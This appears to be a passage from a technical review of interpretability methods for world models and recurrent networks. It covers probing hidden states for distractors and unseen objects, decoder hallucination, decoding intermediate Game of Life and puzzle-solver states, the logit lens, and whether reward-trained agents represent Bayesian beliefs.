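Training a model to reconstruct images can fill its state with irrelevant detail. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) added moving distractors to robot tasks. In a block-pushing task, linear probes recovered the distractors from a reconstruction-based model with an $R^2$ of 0.79, compared with 0.00 for their own model, LeWAM, which has no image decoder. The objects that mattered were easier to decode from LeWAM (0.81 against 0.64). Reconstruction doesn't always have this effect.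 For a version of Dreamer, the $R^2$ for the distractors was 0.03 in the pushing task and 0.81 in a lifting task.

A decoded picture can also look right when the model represents motion poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed DreamerV3 and two models without image decoders on three simple control tasks. Position errors were mostly 0–7% of the errors of a probe fitted to shuffled targets, while velocity errors were 3–22%. A still frame of a pole on a cart looks the same at any speed, so it can't reveal errors in velocity.

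Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also compared predicted internal states with the states the models computed from the real later observations. On the cart task, the $R^2$ between them after ten steps was 64% when DreamerV3 learned from images and 95% when it received the true positions and velocities. Agents with inaccurate predictions could still earn high rewards.

### Memory for unseen objects

In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) looked at objects that have left the camera's view. They studied FloWM, a recurrent world model that predicts camera frames from an agent's actions but doesn't choose actions itself. Six coloured blocks slide around a room and bounce off the walls while the agent moves and turns. FloWM receives 70 frames and then has to predict the next 70 from the actions alone.

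FloWM's memory is a map of the floor around the agent, with 33 × 33 cells and 256 learned features per cell. FloWM keeps five copies of the map, one for standing still and one for each of four directions of movement. At each predicted step, it shifts every copy in its own direction and corrects for the agent's movement. It then mixes the copies with a learned layer, draws a frame from the cells in view, and writes that frame back into the memory.

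McMillen and Yilmaz trained probes to predict the exact cell each block occupies. For blocks within the agent's field of view, a linear probe that used only one cell's features at a time located 96%, and a convolutional probe that used the whole map located 97%. For blocks out of view, the linear probe located 66% and the convolutional probe 89%. The linear probe has 1,282 weights for each colour of block, while the convolutional probe has 7 million, more than half as many as FloWM. So for many unseen blocks, the memory doesn't hold the position in a simple form in the block's own cell, and the larger probe partly computes it.

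Blocks in view also scored 7.5 points higher than blocks out of view that FloWM had last seen equally long ago, even though FloWM receives no frames of either during prediction. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute the gap to the frames that FloWM draws and writes back. Because FloWM computes these frames from its memory, they can't add information about where a block is, but they can make that information easier for a probe to extract. The researchers therefore compare memories only on blocks out of view.

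Blocks that move diagonally don't fit any of the five copies. In videos with more varied motion, the convolutional probe found 73% of unseen blocks with familiar motion but only 4% of those moving diagonally. Fine-tuning FloWM on such videos, with new probes, raised the figure for diagonal motion to 11%. A simple tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers found 93%, although the simulator gave it nearly exact positions while FloWM worked from images.

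### How a decoder fills gaps

An image decoder draws a complete scene from any hidden state, even one that lacks much of the information needed to draw it. If the decoder was trained to minimise squared error, its optimal output for each pixel is that pixel's average value given the hidden state. Suppose it draws the T-maze from above, and the agent has forgotten which side the treasure is on. If the treasure was at the top in half of the training episodes, the decoder draws two half-bright treasures, and the gap in memory is obvious. If it was at the top in 95% of them, the decoder draws a nearly solid treasure at the top and a faint trace at the bottom in every episode. This picture looks sharp and is usually right, but the treasure's position in it comes from the training frequencies, not the agent's memory.

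Misplacing a small object barely changes the overall image error. If the treasure covers one pixel in a 64 × 64 image, a picture that puts it on the wrong side can still have 4,094 of 4,096 pixels correct. Small objects are easily lost this way. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two non-recurrent world models on Breakout and recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly, but the ball's height with an $R^2$ of only about 0.6.

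Guesses are harder to spot when a decoder generates a random plausible image, because it draws one solid treasure on one side or the other. Generating several images from the same hidden state shows which parts vary. Some errors are visible only across a sequence of frames. In *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022), an earlier Dreamer model changed the colours and distorted the shapes of objects as it predicted 35 frames ahead.

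Filling in can affect whole scenes. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe how a model may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. It is safer to use the image decoder only for visualisation and separate probes for measurement, as *H-JEPA* (2026) does.

Hansen and Wang detect some of these errors by drawing a predicted state, encoding the drawing and measuring how far the result is from the original state. A large difference suggests that the picture doesn't match the state, but even with a small difference the picture may not be accurate, because the state may already contain the wrong walls.

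A more direct test uses scenes that break the usual pattern. For the maze, a researcher could record pairs of episodes that differ only in the cue and the treasure's side, then decode the hidden state from each halfway down the corridor, where the current observations are identical. If the drawn treasure follows the cue, the information must have come from the hidden state. If the treasure is at the top both times, the decoder is filling in the usual pattern. Only the treasure should count towards the score, and in this balanced set a decoder that always draws it at the top scores 50%. Such baselines can be much higher, as in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022), where a constant guess about the walls of the smaller mazes is 80.8% accurate.

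If the decoder fails this test, the hidden state may still contain the treasure's side. The decoder may have learned to ignore a weak signal because "up" was nearly always right. Training a new decoder on balanced episodes, with the agent's weights frozen, can show that the information was there, but if the new decoder also fails, the result is harder to interpret. McMillen and Yilmaz had this problem when they trained new probes on FloWM's memory of the varied videos. The probes located 93% of blocks in their training videos but only 6% in new ones. Even on familiar motion they did much worse than the original probe, so we can't infer much about the memory from their failure on diagonal blocks. Better evidence that FloWM itself had failed is that the squared error of its predicted frames was 23 times higher than on the standard videos.

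## Can a network's own decoder show the states it passes through?

A new decoder trained on labelled hidden states may do part of the computation itself. Most networks already contain a decoder, the layers that turn the last hidden state into an output. If a network computes its answer in stages and stores each stage in the same format as the answer, those layers should be able to decode the earlier stages too. Researchers would not have to label the stages or know in advance what they are.

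Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, tested this on networks that predict the future of a small simulated world. Their motivating example is an agent choosing between left and right in a maze. The agent might represent what would happen after going left, and a picture of that state would help people check whether it is choosing safely and for the right reasons.

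### Boards between the first and the last

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a cell with exactly two live neighbours out of eight stays as it is, a cell with exactly three becomes or stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Call the starting board $s_1$ and the board after three steps $s_4$. A network trained only on pairs of $s_1$ and $s_4$ has to learn the rule and apply it three times, with no examples of the boards in between. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) calls this a hidden-step process.

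The network has an encoder $E$ that turns the first board into a hidden state, a recurrent layer $R$ that updates the hidden state, and a decoder $D$ that draws a board. All three are convolutional. The main training objective is

$$D(R(R(R(E(s_1))))) \approx s_4$$

The network observes only one board, and its recurrent layer receives no new input between computation steps, so $s_2$ and $s_3$ are future states relative to that board. After training, Wichers and colleagues fed the two intermediate hidden states to $D$ and compared its outputs with $s_2$ and $s_3$.

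This objective doesn't guarantee that $D$ can decode them, because the network could store $s_2$ in any format that $R$ can use. Wichers and colleagues therefore added an autoencoder loss, which trains the encoder and decoder to reproduce the first board, $D(E(s_1)) \approx s_1$. They averaged its squared error with the main loss. As a result, $D$ can decode the hidden states both before the first recurrent step and after the last one. If $R$ has the same weights at every step, a simple way to get from the first of these states to the last is to compute one step of the Game of Life each time and keep the same format. With separate weights for each step, the first step could switch to another format and the last could switch back, without changing any prediction.

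They also tried to fix the drawings after training. They froze the encoder and the recurrent layer and, as in a generative adversarial network, trained the decoder further against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real Game of Life boards from the decoder's drawings. The decoder is trained to produce drawings that the discriminator classifies as real, while still reproducing the first board and predicting the last. The discriminator checks only whether a drawing looks like a real board, so it doesn't teach the decoder which board belongs at which step.

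A decoder trained this way can produce a convincing but incorrect board, much as the image decoders in the previous section filled in missing detail. These errors are easy to detect in the Game of Life because the rules determine every cell of the true board.

### Scoring the drawings

To score a run, Wichers and colleagues round every pixel of a drawing to alive or dead and count how many drawings match a true intermediate board. With $n$ intermediate drawings $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and $k$ true intermediate boards $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the score is

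$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\min(n, k)} \sum_{i,\,j} f(d_i, b_j)$$

Here $f$ is 0 if fewer than 95% of the cells agree. Otherwise it is 0.5 if another drawing has already matched the same board, and 1 if none has.

When a network takes three steps to predict three steps of the game, there are two drawings and two true intermediate boards. If only one drawing matches a board, the score is 1/2 = 0.5. If both match the same board, it is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If each matches a different board, it is 1, even if the order is wrong. The score can exceed 1 when the network and the game take different numbers of steps. A network that takes three steps to predict two steps of the game produces two drawings for a single intermediate board, so it scores 1 if one drawing matches and 1.5 if both do.

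The 95% threshold is strict for a random starting board. If each cell of $s_1$ is alive with probability one half, then about 27% of the cells of $s_2$ away from the edges are alive. A blank drawing would agree with $s_2$ on only 73% of cells, and a copy of $s_1$ on 55%. The threshold is easier to meet on boards that have settled down, since these barely change from step to step, and Wichers and colleagues sometimes ran the game for a while before taking the first board. Under the formula as written, one drawing can match two nearly identical boards, but this was probably rare, since no average exceeded 1.00 when the step counts were equal.

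### What the drawings showed

Each run's score is an average over 10,000 sequences, and the table gives means over runs. For the last column, Wichers and colleagues scored each run with and without the adversarial training and kept the higher score.

| Game steps | Network steps | Autoencoder loss | Shared weights | Runs | Without adversarial training | With it | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
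| 2 | 2 | yes | yes | 6 | – | – | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | yes | 42 | – | – | 0.99 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | yes | 33 | – | – | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 | no | yes | 22 | 0.44 (10 runs) | 0.43 (10 runs) | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | no | 20 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | yes | yes | 16 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2 | yes | yes | 22 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

With three steps, shared weights and the autoencoder loss, nearly every intermediate drawing matched a distinct true board. The decoder had never been trained to draw those boards from those hidden states, so the matches are hard to attribute to the decoder, and the networks evidently computed the intermediate boards themselves.

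But the result depends heavily on how Wichers and colleagues built and trained the networks. Without the autoencoder loss the score fell to 0.56, and without shared weights it fell to 0.40. Simpler designs scored higher, by 0.14 with one layer in the encoder and decoder instead of three, and by 0.09 with 20 channels instead of more. The autoencoder loss changes the network under study, so the 0.99 applies to a network trained to be readable and is little evidence of whether the output layers of an ordinary network would work as well.

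Retraining the decoder adversarially helped most where the original decoder did worst. When a network had to cover three steps of the game in two steps of its own, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.71. The hidden state must already have held most of a true board, in a format that the original decoder couldn't decode. But it took a retrained decoder to show this, because the network's own decoder had mostly failed.

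Reporting the better of two decoders also raises the averages. For networks with three steps and a two-step game, the mean was 0.65 with adversarial training and 0.73 after choosing the better decoder for each run. Choosing the better decoder requires the true intermediate boards, which nobody would have in the cases the method is meant for. In the comparison with equal step counts, Wichers and colleagues counted only runs that reached 99% training accuracy on the final board. This makes sense for studying how successful networks solve the task, but the scores don't show how readable the states of failed networks are.

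In 15 further runs with three steps, Wichers and colleagues recorded when each drawing first matched its true board on 98% of cells. On average, $s_2$ reached that level 5,533 training steps before $s_4$, and $s_3$ reached it 2,773 training steps before $s_4$. They think the networks learn the intermediate boards first because the final prediction depends on them. If the weights were shared, accumulating errors would also produce this order. A recurrent layer that has almost learned the rule makes a few mistakes at the first step, and each wrong cell can corrupt its neighbours at the next, so the final board takes longest to become accurate. Both explanations assume that the network computes the game step by step.

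The experiments don't include an intervention, though one would be easy to perform because the encoder can represent boards in the format the decoder reads. A researcher could flip one cell of $s_2$, encode the altered board, replace the first intermediate hidden state with the result and run the remaining two steps. If the network uses the decoded board, its final output should match what the rules produce from the altered board, and no cell more than two squares from the flipped one should change.

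### Counting cells, and a failure on chess

The same four researchers describe a harder version in a forum post, *Visualizing neural network planning* (2024). They trained an LSTM to predict only the number of live cells on the final board, so the network never had to output a board. A separate decoder learned to reconstruct the first board from the encoder's output, again with adversarial training. Without that training, the cells in its reconstructions tended to have values between alive and dead.

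Wichers and colleagues measured the correlation between the drawings and the true boards, leaving out the first board but including the last. Across seven combinations of game steps and LSTM steps, with three to nine runs each, the mean correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. These figures aren't comparable with the scores in the table. If a quarter of the cells are alive in each board, drawn and true, a correlation of 0.80 means that 92.5% of cells agree, which would not count as a match in the table. The result is still more impressive in one way, because a task that only requires counting is less likely to make a network keep a board in readable form.

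They then tried a pretrained AlphaZero-style chess network, which chooses moves and evaluates positions. They kept its weights fixed and trained a decoder to draw the current position from the first layer, and the position after the chosen move from the last layer before the two outputs split. If the network evaluates other moves in its middle layers, decoding those layers might show the positions those moves lead to.

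The decoded chess positions mostly didn't show the steps of a search. The decoder often drew the current position with seemingly random pieces added or removed. In one drawing, a rook disappeared and a queen appeared. Some layers decoded to legal queen moves, but not consistently, and adversarial training made no noticeable difference. Wichers and colleagues point out that either the network doesn't search or the method failed to detect it. They suspect that networks plan in a more abstract format than their inputs. Someone planning a day thinks "drive to work" without picturing every turn, and a chess network might similarly represent "attack the kingside" without placing every piece.

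That may be right, but the Game of Life results also suggest a simpler explanation. Removing either weight sharing between layers or the autoencoder loss from those networks cut the score by roughly half or more. A standard AlphaZero network doesn't share weights between layers, and this one wasn't trained with an autoencoder loss. The decoder could therefore have failed even if the chess network did represent whole future positions.

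Another chess network also fits the idea of a different format. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles words. In some positions the network represents its best future moves, and changing its activations on the squares where those moves end has an unusually large effect on the move it chooses. The activations for a few squares can therefore contain information about a future move even if the network has no complete representation of the future board for a decoder to display.

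### The logit lens

Researchers had run a network's output layers early before. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the post *interpreting GPT*. A language model turns its last hidden vector into a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same calculation to a vector $h$ from an earlier layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h) + b_U)$$

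Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final normalisation, $W_U$ is the matrix that maps a vector to scores for the vocabulary, and $b_U$ is an offset that some models lack. In GPT-2, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave plausible guesses, such as words of the right grammatical type, which gradually approached the final prediction.

The post also explains that the lens would show gibberish if each layer rotated its vectors in some arbitrary way that the next layer reversed, even though the model's predictions would stay the same. This is unlikely in GPT-2 because each layer adds its result to the previous vector, which tends to preserve the format, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes. In the Game of Life networks, the shared weights and the autoencoder loss also made such rotations unlikely.

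Even in GPT-2, the lens missed information. One text used the word "plasma" and then repeated the phrase leading up to it. The model correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the last few layers. The model must have represented the word in some other form until then.

The lens's output also differs from an intermediate state. Applied to an early layer of GPT-2, the lens gives a less accurate prediction of the same next word, whereas $s_2$ in the Game of Life is an earlier state of the board rather than a prediction of $s_4$.

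In chess, output layers work better when researchers use them to read moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the move-choosing layers of the chess network Leela to every earlier layer. The ordinary logit lens fails on Leela because the network normalises its vectors after each addition, so the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the normalisation steps. The resulting moves made sense at every layer and improved with depth, from a rating of 351 at the input to 2,268 for the full network.

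In thousands of puzzles, the readout from an intermediate layer showed the winning move, but the network's final output was a different and usually quieter move. Steering the network away from its late preference for safe play recovered the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. This intervention is good evidence about why the network discards the move, and it would have been hard to think of without the readouts.

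### Language models that repeat their layers

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to networks that pass a hidden state through the same layers many times before answering. These networks are recurrent, but they aren't agents, because they receive the whole problem at once and take no actions in an environment. The Game of Life networks weren't agents either, and the chess network chose moves but wasn't recurrent.

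Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, examined Huginn-3.5B, a language model that passes its hidden state repeatedly through four blocks of layers. They gave it sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer without showing its working. If the model worked in stages, 17 should become readable before 34.

Huginn's coda, two further blocks that normally process the last hidden state before the output, often decoded a hidden state differently from the logit lens. After the fourth block, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda gave digits. After the first block, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda gave words such as "clarification". The coda normally receives only the fourth block's output, so its poor decoding of the first block is unsurprising. But a researcher using only one of these decoders would have drawn the wrong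 conclusion about some of the blocks.

Lu and colleagues then used the best block for each decoder to follow 67 sums that the model got right, with single-digit results at both stages. Both the intermediate and final results rose quickly in the rankings, with the final result ahead at the start. The order reversed at around the sixth repetition in most examples, and they don't explain why. They made no interventions, and they don't rule out that the model works in stages that these decoders can't detect. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses the logit lens for a similar purpose, measuring the position at which a known intermediate value of a repeated calculation becomes probable.

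### Puzzle solvers read after every pass

The most striking step-by-step pictures come from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 27-million-parameter network, HRM, on hard Sudokus, 30 × 30 mazes and the grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. HRM has a low-level hidden state $z_L$ that changes at every time step and a high-level hidden state $z_H$ that changes once every few steps. The output layer takes only $z_H$ as input. The network can make up to 16 passes over a puzzle, carrying both states from each pass to the next.

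Wang and colleagues applied the loss after every pass, always with the finished solution as the target. This directly trains $z_H$ to be readable after each pass, and it should decode to an attempt at the whole solution. HRM's readouts are therefore quite different from those of the Game of Life networks, which were never trained on what their intermediate hidden states decoded to. To draw the time steps within a pass as well, Wang and colleagues ran an extra high-level update and then the output layer. Those pictures show what HRM would have answered if it had stopped there.

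In mazes, HRM seemed to mark several possible paths at once, then drop the blocked ones and refine the rest. In Sudoku, it seemed to fill in digits and erase them after reaching contradictions, which Wang and colleagues compare to depth-first search with backtracking. In ARC-AGI, the grid improved more steadily. They present these as impressions from example pictures and leave open which algorithm HRM actually uses.

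Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, dispute that the search is gradual. On a single Sudoku, HRM's error typically drops quickly at first, stays flat for many passes and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches it. The average over many Sudokus falls smoothly because these sudden drops happen at different passes. For example, if 16 puzzles each jump from 60% to 100% of cells correct, one at each of the 16 passes, the average rises by a steady 2.5 points per pass.

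Ren and Liu found that the hidden state often settles near a wrong answer with few rule violations. When they started the state at different points between a wrong answer and the right one, it moved to whichever was closer. HRM also failed on some Sudokus with a single empty cell, and on very easy puzzles it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed this.

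They conclude that HRM guesses. As further evidence, they combined its answers by voting across relabelled copies of each puzzle and several saved versions of the network. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%. This evidence is weaker, because restarts also help many genuine search algorithms that get stuck. HRM's sensitivity to its starting point is stronger evidence against depth-first search, which would keep track of the options it had ruled out.

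### Do the readable states matter?

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested HRM's hidden states by replacing $z_H$ partway through a Sudoku with the $z_H$ from a different puzzle. After a swap at step 4, the share of correct cells fell from 78.3% to 17.7%, although HRM still had most of its passes left and received the original clues again at each one. The output moved towards the other puzzle's solution and even overwrote some of the given digits. Swapping $z_L$ at the same step lowered the share by only 2.3 points. So in Sudoku, the state that the output layer can decode also determines the answer.

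Setting $z_H$ to zero at only the last step lowered performance by 26.0 points, while doing so at every step lowered it by only 19.3 points. Some of the drop may therefore come from combining a zeroed $z_H$ with a $z_L$ that developed alongside a normal $z_H$.

In mazes the roles were partly reversed. Swapping in another maze's $z_L$ reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards, while swapping $z_H$ had little effect until the last step, when it reduced the share by 26 points. This suggests that $z_L$, which the output layer doesn't read, mainly carries the path in progress. The share of valid paths rose from 24.7% at the first readout to 88.7% after one more update, so any exploration of alternative routes must happen very early.

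A state that the output layer can't read may still be informative. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler relative of HRM, shows one example where $z_H$ decodes to a nearly complete Sudoku solution and $z_L$ to nothing sensible. Yet linear probes that Rodrigues and Kang trained on HRM predicted whether a digit broke the rules in its row with 88.2% accuracy from $z_L$ and 88.3% from $z_H$. Removing the directions that such probes used from the hidden states did no more damage than removing random directions. Swapping whole states had large effects, but the probes did not isolate the part responsible.

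Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, also decoded HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model, and found recognisable parts of the solution after the first step. They treat those pictures only as observations. For their causal claims, they added noise to one cell's hidden state and measured where the effects appeared. In the Tiny Recursive Model's mazes, 58% of the resulting change in the high-level state stayed within one cell along the path, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. So individual updates act mostly on nearby cells, and longer routes have to build up over repeated updates.

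Neither set of interventions tests whether HRM backtracks. To test this, a researcher could write one wrong digit into $z_H$ and let HRM fill in others that depend on it. If HRM backtracks, it should later remove the wrong digit and those that depend on it, and should not try the same digit again.

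## Do agents trained for reward keep track of a belief?

Unlike the puzzle solvers in the previous section, which receive the whole problem at once, an agent in a maze has to work with what it has seen so far. Because the belief is a sufficient statistic and is updated step by step, as a hidden state is, an agent trained for reward could do very well by learning to compute it. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained agents learn to do this.

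### Recurrent Q-learning

Lambrechts and colleagues trained their agents to estimate the Q-function. $Q(\eta, a)$ is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $\eta$ and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. A recurrent network processes the history and outputs one estimate per action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards

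$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\eta', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $\eta'$ is the history with the new step added and $\gamma$ is the discount factor (0.98 in the T-maze). The belief plays no part in training. The researchers calculated it separately from the known rules of each environment.

Estimating Q correctly takes more memory than picking an action. In the T-maze, the network must keep track of how far it has walked as well as the treasure's side, because the best achievable return depends on the distance left. With $k$ steps left to the crossroads, this return is $4 \times 0.98^k$, which rises from 1.46 at the start of a 50-step corridor to 4 at the crossroads.

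The second environment, Mountain Hike, is a two-dimensional landscape. The agent observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude, its movements are slightly random, and it gains more reward by staying high and reaching the summit quickly. In a harder version, the agent starts facing one of four directions and doesn't know which. Lambrechts and colleagues tried five kinds of recurrent cell in each environment: the LSTM, the GRU, a simplified GRU called the minimal gated unit, and two "bistable" cells.

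### Estimating mutual information

To measure how much the hidden states reveal about the beliefs, they estimated the mutual information between the two:

$$I(h; b) = \mathbb{E}_{p(h,b)}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

This is zero when $h$ and $b$ are independent, and it measures dependence of any form. When the belief takes a finite number of values, it can't exceed the belief's entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the belief.

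The probabilities in this formula are unknown for a large network, so Lambrechts and colleagues used an algorithm called the mutual information neural estimator (MINE). It trains a second network, $T$, to score pairs of hidden states and beliefs, using the inequality

$$I(h; b) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(h,b)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed}}[e^{T(h,b)}]$$

with both sides in natural-log units. Real pairs come from the same moment of an episode, and mixed pairs combine a hidden state with a belief drawn independently. Training raises the right-hand side, which rewards $T$ for giving high scores to real pairs and low scores to mixed ones.

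Suppose the hidden state and the belief both contain only the treasure's side, and the belief is certain of it. Real pairs always agree, and mixed pairs agree half the time. If $T$ gives a score of $\log 2$ to pairs that agree and a very large negative score to the rest, the bound is $\log 2 - \log(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2) = \log 2$, or one bit, which is the true value. A worse $T$ gives a lower estimate, just as a worse probe does.

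In Mountain Hike the belief has no usable formula, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a set of sampled positions and used the whole set as input to $T$.

### Information and return

In the 50-step maze, the estimated information and the return (the total discounted reward) rose together during training, with a linear correlation of 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits of estimated information reached the best return. An optimal agent visits each of the 102 states equally often and is always certain where it is, so the maximum is $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits.

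| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Information of the best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 | at least 5 bits |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 | at least 5 bits |
| T-maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 | at least 4.5 bits |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | – |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 | – |

The correlations combine all five cells and all stages of training, so any two quantities that improve with training will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Cells that struggled to earn reward, such as the LSTM in the mazes, also had less information, which is stronger evidence of a link.

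A hidden state can pass the 5-bit threshold without encoding where the treasure is. If it tracks the agent's position perfectly but has lost the cue, it still has $\log_2 51 = 5.67$ bits of information about the belief. Most of the measured information concerns position, and the total alone doesn't show whether the one bit that determines the correct turn is included.

Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drift at random and have no effect on reward, and gave the agents noisy observations of them. In GRU agents, information about the relevant part of the belief rose during training, while information about the irrelevant part fell. Both trends continued long after the agents had reached their best return. So the agents were not moving towards the complete belief, which would include the drifting variables.

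### A network that records everything

Mutual information could also be high because the hidden state stores the history verbatim. The belief is a function of the history, so a hidden state that stored every observation and action would have the maximum possible information about the belief.

The maze with two noisy cues, each right 80% of the time, shows the problem. After both cues, the belief in "up" is 0.94, 0.06 or 0.50, with probabilities 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32 respectively. The entropy of this distribution over belief values is 1.58 bits.

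| What the hidden state stores | Bits stored | Information about the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues, in order | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| The belief | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Only the second cue | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Mutual information shows that the third network has lost information, but it doesn't distinguish the first network, which has computed nothing, from the second. The problem is worse in the deterministic T-maze. If an agent always walks straight to the crossroads, each of the 102 states has exactly one history, so the state, the belief and the history all carry the same information.

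Recurrent networks may well store their history without being trained to. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, suspected this when they found that the states of some untrained networks already mapped closely onto Bayesian statistics. They attribute it to a "reservoir effect", in which almost every input history takes a large random network through a different sequence of hidden states.

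If that is right, an untrained network could already have close to the maximum information about the belief. The rise that Lambrechts and colleagues measured would then be partly due to the information becoming easier for MINE to detect. Information about the irrelevant variables fell, which is the best evidence in their study that the network does not simply record its inputs, since such a record would keep those variables too.

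### Mapping in both directions

Mikulik and colleagues used a test that can detect when a network stores its history. They trained LSTMs on families of tasks and drew a new task for each 20-step episode, so the network had to use its hidden state to learn about the current task. In ten families, the network predicted the next observation, such as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it played a two-armed bandit, choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. Only the bandit agents learned from reward.

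The best possible player of a bandit that pays out or doesn't needs to remember only the number of successes and failures for each arm. These counts determine the belief about the payoffs. Mikulik and colleagues asked whether the LSTM and this Bayes-optimal agent could simulate each other. One machine simulates another if some function $\phi$ translates the second machine's states into the first's, such that the outputs agree and the updates match:

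$$\phi(\text{update}(s, x)) = \text{update}'(\phi(s), x)$$

Translating a state and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then translating it. In practice, they trained an MLP as $\phi$, then measured the errors in the translated states and in the outputs computed from them.

Translating LSTM states into Bayesian ones is decoding, and a network that only stores a verbatim record of its history passes this test. It also meets the requirement on updates, because if $\phi$ computes the correct belief from every stored history, it still does so after the next observation is stored. Translating in the other direction fails for such a network. "Up, down" and "down, up" give the same belief but leave different records, and no function can map one belief to two hidden states.

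The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. Translating LSTM states into Bayesian states also worked well, but translating Bayesian states into LSTM states sometimes produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think the LSTMs kept distinctions that don't matter. For example, an LSTM may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although the counts are the same. Training doesn't penalise such distinctions. For the bandits, even untrained networks had low state errors, so the evidence from decoding is weakest for the agents that learned from reward.

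Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the test on more varied tasks, including bandits whose payoffs change over time. Agents trained only for reward came close to the best return in most tasks. Yet the belief never determined the state of their recurrent layer, which always held information beyond the belief.

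Their agents also had a narrow layer between the recurrent layer and the outputs. When the researchers replaced this layer's activations in the changing bandits with ones computed from the belief alone, the agents lost little return. This is fairly good evidence that these agents chose their actions using little information beyond the belief, even though their memory held more.

The result doesn't extend to every task. In one bandit, one of ten arms pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh arm pays very little, but its payoff reveals which arm pays 5. Agents trained only for reward learned to try the eleventh arm first, but they didn't consistently use what it revealed, and their internal states matched the belief poorly. When Kuo and colleagues instead trained the recurrent layer to predict observations and rewards, the agents solved the task, and their narrow layer matched the belief much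 more closely.

### A simpler map

A linear map from hidden state to belief is better evidence than an MLP. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested a linear map on GRUs with 50 units. The networks learned to predict reward in a task designed for mice, in which an odour precedes a drink by 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In a second version, 10% of trials have no drink. The longer the wait in this version, the more likely it is that no drink is coming, so a good prediction depends on a changing belief.

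A linear map from the trained networks explained 61% of the variance of the beliefs in the first version and 67% in the second, compared with 38% and 41% before training. The belief has 25 components, while training used only one number, the predicted value. The hidden states also changed over time in a similar way to beliefs, but only in trained networks.

However, a hidden state did not need to resemble the belief to support accurate value estimates. Smaller networks had less belief-like hidden states but estimated value about as well as larger ones, and even some untrained networks supported accurate estimates. These networks took no actions, so the results show what learning to predict reward can produce, but not what an agent needs in order to act.

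### The geometry of beliefs

The most precise matches between activations and beliefs come from networks trained to predict sequences. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), a small transformer learned to predict symbols emitted by a machine that moves at random among three hidden states. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs in this task form a fractal, and a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of beliefs with inputs, the map sent every point to the centre.

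A second process emits two random bits followed by a third bit that depends on both. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about its state, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the decoded points matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The transformer therefore retained differences between beliefs that affect only the prediction of later symbols.

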